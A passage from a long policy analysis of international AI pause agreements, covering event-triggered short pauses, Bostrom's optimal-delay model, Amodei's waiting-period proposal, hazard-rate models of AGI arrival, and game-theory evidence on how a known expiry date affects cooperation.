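Scher and colleagues also doubt that more capable AI would solve the alignment problem. Early AGIs might not be good enough to solve it quickly, and more advanced ones would be more dangerous to create. Researchers would also need to know that these systems were aligned or could at least do useful work safely. If these doubts are justified, the fragility of an agreement is not a good reason to prefer Plan A. If the deal collapsed after five years of Plan A, the leading states could already have AI as good as the best human experts, and their breakout time to superintelligence would be much shorter than after five years of a halt.

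## The case for a short pause begun late

A third view is that a pause should begin after a particular event instead of on a set date. Governments would let AI development continue until a system showed some agreed capability, such as doing AI research without human help. They would then halt development for months, or perhaps a year or two, while researchers tested the system and made it safer.

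The main advantage of a short pause begun late is that nobody has to forecast when AGI will arrive. A pause that begins when the capability appears covers the months that matter, whether they come in 2028 or 2045, and leaves development unrestricted in the safe years before them. A government that thinks AGI is distant can sign easily, because it expects to give up nothing for a long time. Researchers could also study the dangerous system itself, which they could not do if a long halt had stopped it from being built.

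The best-known proposal for a short pause would have started it early. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading lab paused and no government intervened. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Had the labs agreed, they could have resumed in the fall of 2023, years before the systems that most worry forecasters. Supporters of a late pause can argue that pausing then would have used up the public's willingness to accept a pause before more dangerous systems arrived.

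### Bostrom's model of the best delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed argument for a short pause begun late. He asks when people alive today should want developers to launch superintelligence, if what matters is the length and quality of those people's lives. This person-affecting perspective gives no weight to future generations who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging, so delaying it would also lead to deaths.

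His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

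A second model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. It has four parameters:

- *m*₀, the yearly death rate before launch, is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch today.
- *g* is the fraction by which safety work cuts the remaining risk each year.

With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that maximizes life expectancy is

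*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If this is zero or negative, people should want an immediate launch. The formula gives the following delays in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

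Suppose launching AGI carries a 50% risk of failure, and that risk falls by 10% a year. An immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life. If they wait 9.4 years, the risk falls to about 19% and the average rises to about 910 years, even though a fifth of them die before the launch. Waiting longer than that gains them nothing, because another year of safety work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded.

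The best delay is short when safety work is fast, because the work is soon done, and often zero when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. A long delay is worthwhile only if the starting risk is high.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year follows from a life expectancy of 40 years only if people are equally likely to die in every year, but most people die old. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's death toll for the first years of a delay is therefore about three times too high. At a death rate of 0.8%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about a decade instead of eight months.

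### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on its precursors, and he expects moderate progress. Once developers have a system ready to deploy, researchers can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. He then expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown.

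On these assumptions, a month of delay improves safety the most just after AGI becomes available. The best pause at that point often lasts a few months or a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to approach AGI, they would often do best to speed up and reach that period sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move fast toward AGI and then slow down before deploying it fully.

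The short pause is less sensitive to the death rate in this version. When Bostrom cut the pre-launch death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause grew only modestly, partly because he also discounted future years by 3% annually. The short pause depends much more on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess. Studying the real system might instead reveal problems that nobody had noticed in weaker ones, which would raise the estimated risk.

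In a further version, researchers must learn from tests how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. This counts against any pause of fixed length, including a short one. If development resumed by default after a six-month pause, the system would be released even if it had failed every test.

Bostrom says the paper leaves out future generations and more exotic questions, such as the moral status of digital minds. It also assumes one person could choose the launch date, though in reality nobody controls it. He therefore says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He finds a pause most attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends once a competitor catches up. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might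 suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle.

### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model leaves out most of what people want. He cares about future generations himself, and he thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that the paper does not mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of arranging deniability, so that he can promote a reckless conclusion and then say he was only exploring one moral perspective.

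Bostrom has answered similar criticism in online discussion of the paper. He said he would not defend the person-affecting perspective as correct all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He had done the same for the opposite perspective in earlier papers on future generations. He also argued that governments in practice care far more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future.

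This is a fair defense of the paper as philosophy, but even on this defense the results should not settle policy. Even a little concern for the future changes them a lot. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would then accept a delay of almost 20 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

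### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a much shorter delay that also starts with an event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlines US legislation to slow AI development. One of its principles is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

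The proposal is for a domestic law, so Congress would regulate companies without making any promise to other governments, and would remain free to repeal the law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the federal rules should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei supports coordination with China on safety, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The waiting period alone would not prevent a company from using older models to help train its next one.

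The proposal still shows how a term can start without a forecast, because each big advance would start a new term in whatever year it came.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of only 14 days for itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if its safety work is not ready.

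Two analyses suggest that these waits would gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses rely on modeling by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

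Amodei himself had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year, unless the agency extended it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total even if disaster were six model generations away. He adds that Anthropic should not make longer waits depend on what its competitors do.

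### Recognizing the moment to stop

A late pause works only if governments notice the capability meant to trigger it in time. Recursive self-improvement is an obvious candidate. In June 2026 Anthropic urged AI labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). But AI is taking over this work gradually, so it may have no clear start date.

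Recent estimates show how uncertain the timing of a late pause would be. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If a treaty had required a pause once progress reached twice the historical rate, this estimate could not have established whether Anthropic had reached that threshold.

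The estimate also surprised forecasters. The most bullish of Lifland and colleagues had given fully automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A government that waits for clear evidence could have very little time left to act on it.

Drafters could choose something easier to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Developers would promise not to cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other methods, because perplexity scores are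 hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training. A developer could also evade the limits by building a very capable model that predicts the measured text poorly.

Another option is to stop a company when it cannot convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would probably get weak cases approved.

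Governments could allow for these errors by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. But the pause would then begin earlier and have to last longer, because researchers would not yet have the system meant to speed up their work. With a large enough margin, a short pause begun late becomes much like a fixed term begun now, including years of restraint that may prove unnecessary.

### An agreement ready before the trigger

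Governments would also need an agreement ready. The final Iran deal took about twenty months to negotiate after the interim agreement of November 2013, longer than many of the pauses under discussion. If the United States and China began talks only when the capability appeared, they might still be negotiating when the pause should have ended.

The two states could instead sign in advance and have the limits take effect only once a trigger was met. The hard part would be deciding who could declare that it had been met. If both states had to agree, the one that was ahead could deny that its system qualified. If a panel of experts decided, the leading state would have a reason to hide its best system from the panel. A government that expected to be behind would want an early trigger, and one that expected to be ahead would want a late one. They would find it easier to agree while neither knew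 which it would be, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

Verification would have to begin earlier still. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that outside auditors must be able to check how AI companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any limit, including a delay on using new models internally. The tools for this are still immature. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and lists measuring AI progress, research automation and compute use as part of the groundwork that still has to be done.

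A late pause would also begin when breakout time was shortest, because a state that had already built AGI would only have to start using it. The other side might have only days to respond, so inspectors would need to be in the data centers before the pause began.

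## Whether a fixed term covers the arrival date

A fixed term that begins now requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive, unlike a pause that begins when a dangerous capability appears. A five-year cap starting in January 2027 would cover the arrival date if someone would otherwise have built AGI in 2029, but not if it would have taken until 2034. A simple model can use a forecast to estimate the chance that a term covers the arrival date, and roughly what a state gives up by signing.

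### The chance that AGI would have arrived

The model uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that without an agreement AGI has a constant hazard rate *h*. In a short interval of length *dt*, the chance that nobody builds it is 1 − *h dt*. Multiplying these chances together over a term of *D* years gives exp(−*hD*), so the chance that AGI would have arrived within the term is

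1 − exp(−*hD*).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same formula to an AI catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 11%, because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed without one.

A forecaster's median date determines the hazard rate, *h*. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within *M* years, then *h* = ln 2 / *M*. A median of 3 years, close to Hassabis's forecast, gives a hazard rate of 0.231 per year, and Ord's median of 12 years gives 0.058.

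| Median arrival without a deal | 5-year term | 10-year term | 15-year term | 20-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 12 years | 25% | 44% | 58% | 69% |

The chance that a term covers the arrival date depends only on the ratio of the term to the median, so a 20-year term is as likely to cover it under the longer forecast as a 5-year term is under the shorter one. For a 90% chance, a term must last about 3.3 times the median, which is 10 years under the shorter forecast and 40 under the longer. Finke's recommended five-year term would probably be long enough if Hassabis is right, but probably not if Ord is.

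The forecast has to assume there is no agreement. Many published forecasts don't make clear whether they assume this, and some may already allow for governments slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and that its earlier ones were ambiguous.

### Rising and falling hazard rates

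A constant hazard rate is convenient but implausible. It implies that ten years of research bring AGI no closer, since the chance of success is the same in the eleventh year as in the first. Economic models of companies racing to invent something have the same problem when they assume a constant hazard rate. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that this assumption makes the companies' accumulated knowledge irrelevant to their behavior, and builds a model in which it matters. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a company's hazard rate depends on the total time it has spent on research.

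For AI, the hazard rate should rise at first, as companies add chips, improve their algorithms and use AI to do more of the research. Suppose it starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, with the same medians as before:

| Median arrival, rising hazard | 5-year term | 10-year term | 15-year term | 20-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 12 years | 11% | 38% | 66% | 85% |

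If the hazard rises over time, a term shorter than the median is less likely to cover the arrival date, and a longer term is more likely to. On the 12-year forecast, a five-year term's chance of covering that date falls by more than half.

The hazard rate could also fall later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that by 2030 AI is on track to use a huge share of the chips and memory manufactured. Companies could then no longer expand training by diverting chips from phones and games, so progress might slow if AGI had not yet arrived.

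Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. A government that gives even odds to the 3-year and 12-year forecasts should put the chance that a five-year term covers the arrival date at 47%. If five years of unrestrained research passed without AGI, the government should lower its confidence in the 3-year forecast from 50% to 30%, and expect AGI to be less likely in the sixth year than in the first.

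Forecasters who give full distributions seem to expect the hazard, the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already, to rise and then fall. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on each side. That interval and his median imply an average hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6.5% from then until 2038, and less than 2% afterward. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 20%, a little below the 25% in the first table. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, implies a hazard of about 11% in the first year, 20% a year for the next three, and 8% a year after that.

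Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts expect it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so a five-year term would have at most about an 8% chance of covering the date. The survey defines AGI strictly, requiring it to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. But the results still show that 12 years is not an extreme forecast.

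### What a term costs a state

Suppose a state would gain *V* from having AGI on the day it arrives, and discounts later gains at a rate *r* per year. Without a deal, AGI arrives at time *t* with probability density *h* exp(−*ht*) and is then worth *V* exp(−*rt*) today. Adding up all the possible dates gives the value of the state's option to have AGI:

*Vh* / (*h* + *r*).

At a discount rate of 5%, the option is worth 0.82*V* if the median is 3 years and 0.54*V* if it is 12.

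What the state loses by signing depends on what happens to progress during the term. If restraint freezes progress, researchers resume in 2032 exactly where they stopped in 2027. Every possible arrival date moves back by *D* years, and the option is worth

*V* exp(−*rD*) *h* / (*h* + *r*).

At a 5% annual discount rate, a five-year delay reduces the option's value to the state by 22%. The reduction would be the same if the hazard rate were rising or falling, because the freeze makes every possible arrival date five years later.

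The other possibility is that the limits block only the last step, such as the large training run, while everything that leads up to it continues. An AGI that would have arrived during the term then becomes available as soon as the term ends, and one that would have arrived later is not delayed at all. In this case progress is stored and released at expiry, and the option is worth

*V*[(1 − exp(−*hD*)) exp(−*rD*) + exp(−(*h* + *r*)*D*) *h* / (*h* + *r*)].

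On the 12-year forecast, there is a 25% chance that AGI is ready when a five-year term ends. After discounting, this is worth 0.195*V* today. Otherwise the state has the same option it started with, but five years later, which adds 0.313*V*. The total is 0.508*V*, compared with 0.536*V* without a deal, so the term lowers the value to the state by about 0.03*V*.

The table gives the cost of each term as a share of *V*. These numbers illustrate how the model works and do not estimate what AGI is worth to any government.

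| Term | 3-year median, frozen | 3-year median, stored | 12-year median, frozen | 12-year median, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 15 years | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 20 years | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

A more impatient government would lose more. If it discounted at 10% a year, it would lose 0.27*V* or 0.15*V* from a five-year term on the shorter forecast, and 0.14*V* or 0.05*V* on the longer one.

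### Between frozen and stored

A real agreement would probably fall between the two cases, since a cap on training runs would stop some kinds of progress and not others. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause that stops research on AI capabilities while computing power keeps growing. The model assumes that this growth doubles research capacity every year, and that without a pause it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A one-year pause at the start of that period would delay AI that surpasses human scientists by only about five months, because researchers would have more computing power when they resumed and would work faster.

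A state could also take the benefit as money instead of time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that a company starting a year late could repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. AGI would still come a year late, but the company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research.

Stored progress means that parties give up less by joining an agreement, which could help negotiators. But they give up less because the agreement delays AGI less.

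### A short term is cheap because it restrains little

If progress is stored, a five-year term delays AGI by an average of about eight months on the 12-year forecast and two years on the 3-year forecast. In both cases the state gives up about 0.04*V* for each year of expected delay. The total loss is only 0.03*V* on the 12-year forecast because there is a 75% chance that the term delays nothing.

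This result is stronger if the hazard rises over time. On the 12-year forecast, what a government expects to give up by accepting a five-year term falls from about 0.03*V* to less than 0.01*V*, because AGI is even less likely to arrive during the term. Governments might sign such an agreement easily, but signing would be weak evidence that they were ready to give up AGI when it was close.

If a treaty freezes progress, even a short term delays AGI by its full length, whenever AGI was forecast to arrive. A government that wants a modest treaty to achieve something should therefore care at least as much about how completely the treaty stops progress as about how long it lasts.

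### States with different forecasts

Two states can agree on the value of AGI and still disagree about how much they would lose by accepting a fixed term. With stored progress, a government that expects AGI in 3 years would estimate the loss from a five-year term at three times what a government that expects it in 12 years would. With a rising hazard, the ratio is about ten. If progress is frozen, the ratio is only about 1.5, because the term would then delay AGI even if it would otherwise have arrived after the term ended.

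Disagreement between governments about when AGI will arrive can help negotiators. A government that doubts AGI is near thinks it is giving up little, so a modest offer, such as access to existing models, might be enough to persuade it to sign. A government that expects AGI soon would want more in return, although it might also be more worried about the danger.

The difference also gives governments a reason to misstate their forecasts. A government could claim to expect AGI within two years in order to ask for more compensation, and its rivals would find this hard to disprove because serious forecasters disagree so widely. A state that signed because it thought AGI was distant might also change its mind during the term and find that it had agreed to give up much more than it intended.

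### The rising price of renewal

Forecasts can change a lot in much less than five years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. If a treaty were meant to prevent that system, the chance that a five-year term would cover its arrival would have risen from a little under 60% to almost 80%.

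Suppose a state signs a five-year agreement when the median arrival date for AGI is 12 years away, and at expiry the median is only 3 years away. If progress is frozen, the state would lose 0.12*V* in the first term and 0.18*V* by renewing for another five years. If progress is stored and researchers know at expiry that AGI would still take a median of 3 years, the state would lose 0.09*V* by renewing, three times its first-term loss with stored progress. If they know instead that one large training run would produce AGI at once, it would lose 0.22*V*, about eight times that first-term loss.

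With stored progress, the state's expected loss from each year of restraint is a year's interest on *V*, multiplied by the chance that AGI would already have arrived without the restraint. That chance grows over time, so the yearly loss rises even if nobody changes their forecast. On the 12-year forecast, there is a 25% chance after five years that AGI is ready to build, though no one may know it. The state would therefore lose about 0.08*V* from a second five-year term, nearly three times as much as from the first. With a rising hazard, it would lose more than six times as much from the second term as from the first.

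Governments therefore give up the most by renewing the limits at the point when renewal matters most. A government that fears AGI would also gain more from renewing then, so not every government would necessarily refuse. But governments weigh the benefits and dangers of AGI differently, and the one that expects the most benefit and the least danger would have the most reason to let the limits lapse. A treaty that settles the terms of renewal in advance would at least spare governments from bargaining over them at the worst time.

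Research on nuclear weapons programs supports part of this argument. The political scientists Bas and Coe model deals that stop a state from pursuing a bomb, and find historical support for their predictions. In their model, a late deal, made when others believe the state is close to a bomb, must offer it more than an early one. A state that expects such an offer later will refuse an early deal and continue its program.

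By the same reasoning, a state that expected generous terms at renewal would have a reason to advance as far as it lawfully could during the first term. But Bas and Coe also predict that deals are more likely early or late than in between, because the threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late one. A late agreement therefore remains possible even if it requires larger concessions. This comparison, like the one with the Iran deal, is imperfect because an AI agreement would also have to restrain the leading states.

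### Catastrophe, rivals and new information

The losses above rest on the assumptions that AGI is safe and that the state will get it. Dropping the first assumption lowers them considerably. Suppose, as in one of Bostrom's examples, that launching AGI today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, that safety work cuts this risk by 10% a year with or without a deal, and that a catastrophe leaves the state with nothing. If progress is frozen, the state then loses about 0.02*V* from a five-year term on the 3-year forecast and 0.05*V* on the 12-year one, instead of 0.18*V* and 0.12*V*. The loss is now smaller on the 3-year forecast because an early AGI would arrive while the risk was still high, so a state that expects AGI soon gains more from waiting.

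If progress is stored, the state gains slightly on either forecast, by 0.01*V* or less. These results include only the loss of AGI's benefits as the harm from a catastrophe, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives would gain more from the term. The results also depend on safety work going equally well under the limits, and a crude cap on computing power might hinder that work.

Having a rival further reduces what a state gives up by accepting restraint. If two evenly matched states each value building AGI first at *V* and would lose just as much if the other did, the race is worth nothing to either of them on average, so neither gives up anything by agreeing to mutual restraint. But they could be willing to sign an agreement and still be unwilling to comply, because a state that secretly broke it and won would gain *V*.

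*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI as an asset of uncertain value and includes both rivalry and safety. The payoff from deploying AGI depends on how long the developer has spent learning to make it safe. The decision to deploy comes from comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's, not from the random growth in AGI's economic value. This suggests that the simple option price leaves out much of what would decide a real race.

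In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two rivals could voluntarily sustain a pause. Both gain from pausing together, because the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs without letting either pull ahead. But each has to pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from advancing in secret, and the monitoring gets more expensive as growing computing power shortens the time available to respond.

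In Gan's main example, monitoring is worth its cost for 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they don't set a maximum length for a treaty, but they show that a five-year term could fail well before expiry even if it would leave both states better off overall.

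The model also leaves out what governments learn during the term. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studies companies that do not know how hard an invention is. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a company is less likely to win but has reason to think the invention is easier than it had feared. Similarly, a breakthrough on small models under a cap could lead both states to expect AGI sooner, and give the one that had fallen behind new reasons to fear the end of the term and to prepare for it.

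## Whether states wait out an expiry date

Critics of the Iran deal feared that Iran would comply until the limits expired and then move quickly toward a bomb. The prediction from game theory is more pessimistic: a known end date can destroy an agreement long before the date arrives. Experiments support a weaker version of this prediction. Governments have prepared for the end of an arms control limit in a few cases, but it is often unclear whether the expiry date was the reason.

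### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose two states under a five-year cap on AI training decide each year whether to obey it. Both do better if both obey than if both race, but each does best by racing while the other obeys. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and write *T* for the payoff from racing alone, *R* for the payoff when both obey, *P* for the payoff when both race, and *S* for the payoff from obeying alone, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If the states choose only once, each should race, because racing gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does.

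Repeating the choice helps because a state can respond to a breach by racing the following year. But in 2031, the last year of the cap, there is no following year, so both states race. In 2030 each knows that the other will race in 2031 whatever happens, so it gains nothing by holding back, and both race then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to 2029, 2028 and 2027, so the agreement fails in its first year.

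It doesn't work if nobody knows which year is the last. Suppose that after each year there is a probability *δ* that the agreement lasts another year, and that each state will obey until the other breaks the cap and will then race for good. Obeying is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Breaking the cap earns *T* in the first year and *P* in every later one, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Obeying is at least as good if

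*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For example, let *T* be 100, *R* 65 and *P* 35. The threshold is then 0.54. If there is an even chance of another year, obeying is worth 130 points and breaking the cap 135, so the agreement fails. If *R* rises to 75 and *P* to 45, the threshold falls to 0.45. With the same even chance, obeying is now worth 150 and breaking the cap 145, so the agreement can survive.

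AI could make the threshold much higher. If racing alone were worth 1,000 points in the first example, *δ* would have to be at least 0.97, so the agreement could survive only if its chance of ending in any year were about 3% or less. The formula also assumes that the other state can retaliate after a breach, so an uncertain end date would not deter a breakout that was decisive before the other state could respond.

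An expiry date is also not a true last round if the parties might renew. Suppose the cap runs in five-year terms, with the first set of payoffs. A state that breaks it in the final year gains 35 points but loses 30 for every later year in which both would have obeyed, or 150 for each renewed term. The expected loss equals the gain if the chance of renewal at the end of each term is about 19%. Backward induction therefore applies only if states are fairly sure that the agreement will end.

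### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested this with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using the two sets of payoffs above. Students played in pairs, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Some knew that each game would last exactly four rounds. For others, a roll of a four-sided die after each round gave a three-in-four chance of another, so games lasted four rounds on average. Each student played several games, always against a new partner, and earned a dollar for every 200 points. The table shows how often the students cooperated after their first three games.

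| Round | Known end after four rounds | Random end, four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

By the last round of the fixed game, students cooperated about as rarely as those who played only a single round. Students who knew when the game would end also cooperated less in the first round than those who didn't, even though both groups could expect to play the same number of rounds. This fits the theory, although a third of the students in the fixed game still began by cooperating.

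The exact payoffs also mattered. With an even chance of another round, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds when the payoffs met the condition for cooperation and in 3% when they did not.

Even so, players in the random game defected more often than they cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh game, people cooperated in the first round 49% of the time when the condition held and 14% when it did not. Many probably defected because they were afraid of cooperating alone. The condition doesn't account for that risk because it leaves out *S*.

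A stricter condition requires cooperation to be worthwhile even if the other player is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects. This raises the threshold to 0.67 in both of Dal Bó's games. The cooperation rate was 56% in experiments that met the stricter condition. An agreement between wary states would likewise need to be well above the basic threshold.

### Evidence that the end date matters less

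Other experiments found a smaller effect. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, an early version of a study by Normann and Wallace (2004), reports on 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, who each played at least 22 rounds with a single partner. Over those rounds, the students cooperated 42% of the time when they knew the game would end after round 22, and 51% when they were told only that it would last at least that long. With a random ending after round 22, the rate was 60% if the chance of each further round was one in six, and 61% if it was five in six.

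None of these differences was statistically significant, as expected with only ten pairs in each group. Behavior also varied widely within the groups. With a known end, three pairs cooperated almost throughout and three almost never did. The known end significantly reduced cooperation only in the last three rounds. The published version, Normann and Wallace (2012), *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, also found no significant effect on average cooperation, and suggested that people may need practice before backward induction affects their behavior.

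Dal Bó and Fréchette consider this result uninformative because the students played only one repeated game and had no chance to learn. That may make it a better guide to how states would behave, since the United States and China would also be entering their first agreement to limit frontier AI without practice. But their officials could study the end date for years and would know how earlier treaties had ended.

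As players gain experience, a known end affects their behavior more, but the change is slow. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, each with a known length of four or eight rounds and payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder. The students gradually settled on cooperating up to a certain round and then defecting. If one player plans to defect from round seven, the other does best to defect from round six, so cooperation should break down progressively earlier.

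In the eight-round game with easier payoffs, the most common point of breakdown moved only about one round earlier for every ten games, while first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. Embrey and colleagues then simulated players who learned as the students had, and found that some cooperation survived even after 1,000 games. Cooperation fell to low levels much sooner with harder payoffs or only four rounds.

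Longer games helped because they made cooperation more valuable without increasing the risk of trying it. A player who stops cooperating after the first betrayal can be betrayed only once, however long the game. With the easier payoffs, cooperating until betrayed is a better bet than always defecting if a player thinks the other is at least 41% likely to cooperate in a four-round game, or at least 19% likely in an eight-round one. A longer fixed term could therefore make early compliance more attractive even though everyone knows when it ends.

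### From students to states

Governments differ from these students in ways that mostly favor cooperation. They can talk to each other, and *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel, 2018) found that when opponents could communicate freely, 95% to 100% cooperated at the start of a game with a known end. Groups also make most government decisions, and *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) found that two-person teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals when the end was uncertain. Finally, governments can act at any time instead of once a round. In experiments that allow this, players cooperate at least as much with a known end as with a random one, and learn to postpone defection until closer to the end.

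States also have to deal with each other after a treaty ends. The students in Dal Bó's experiment never met the same partner again, whereas a government that began an AI race on January 1, 2032 could still lose trade, alliances and other treaties.

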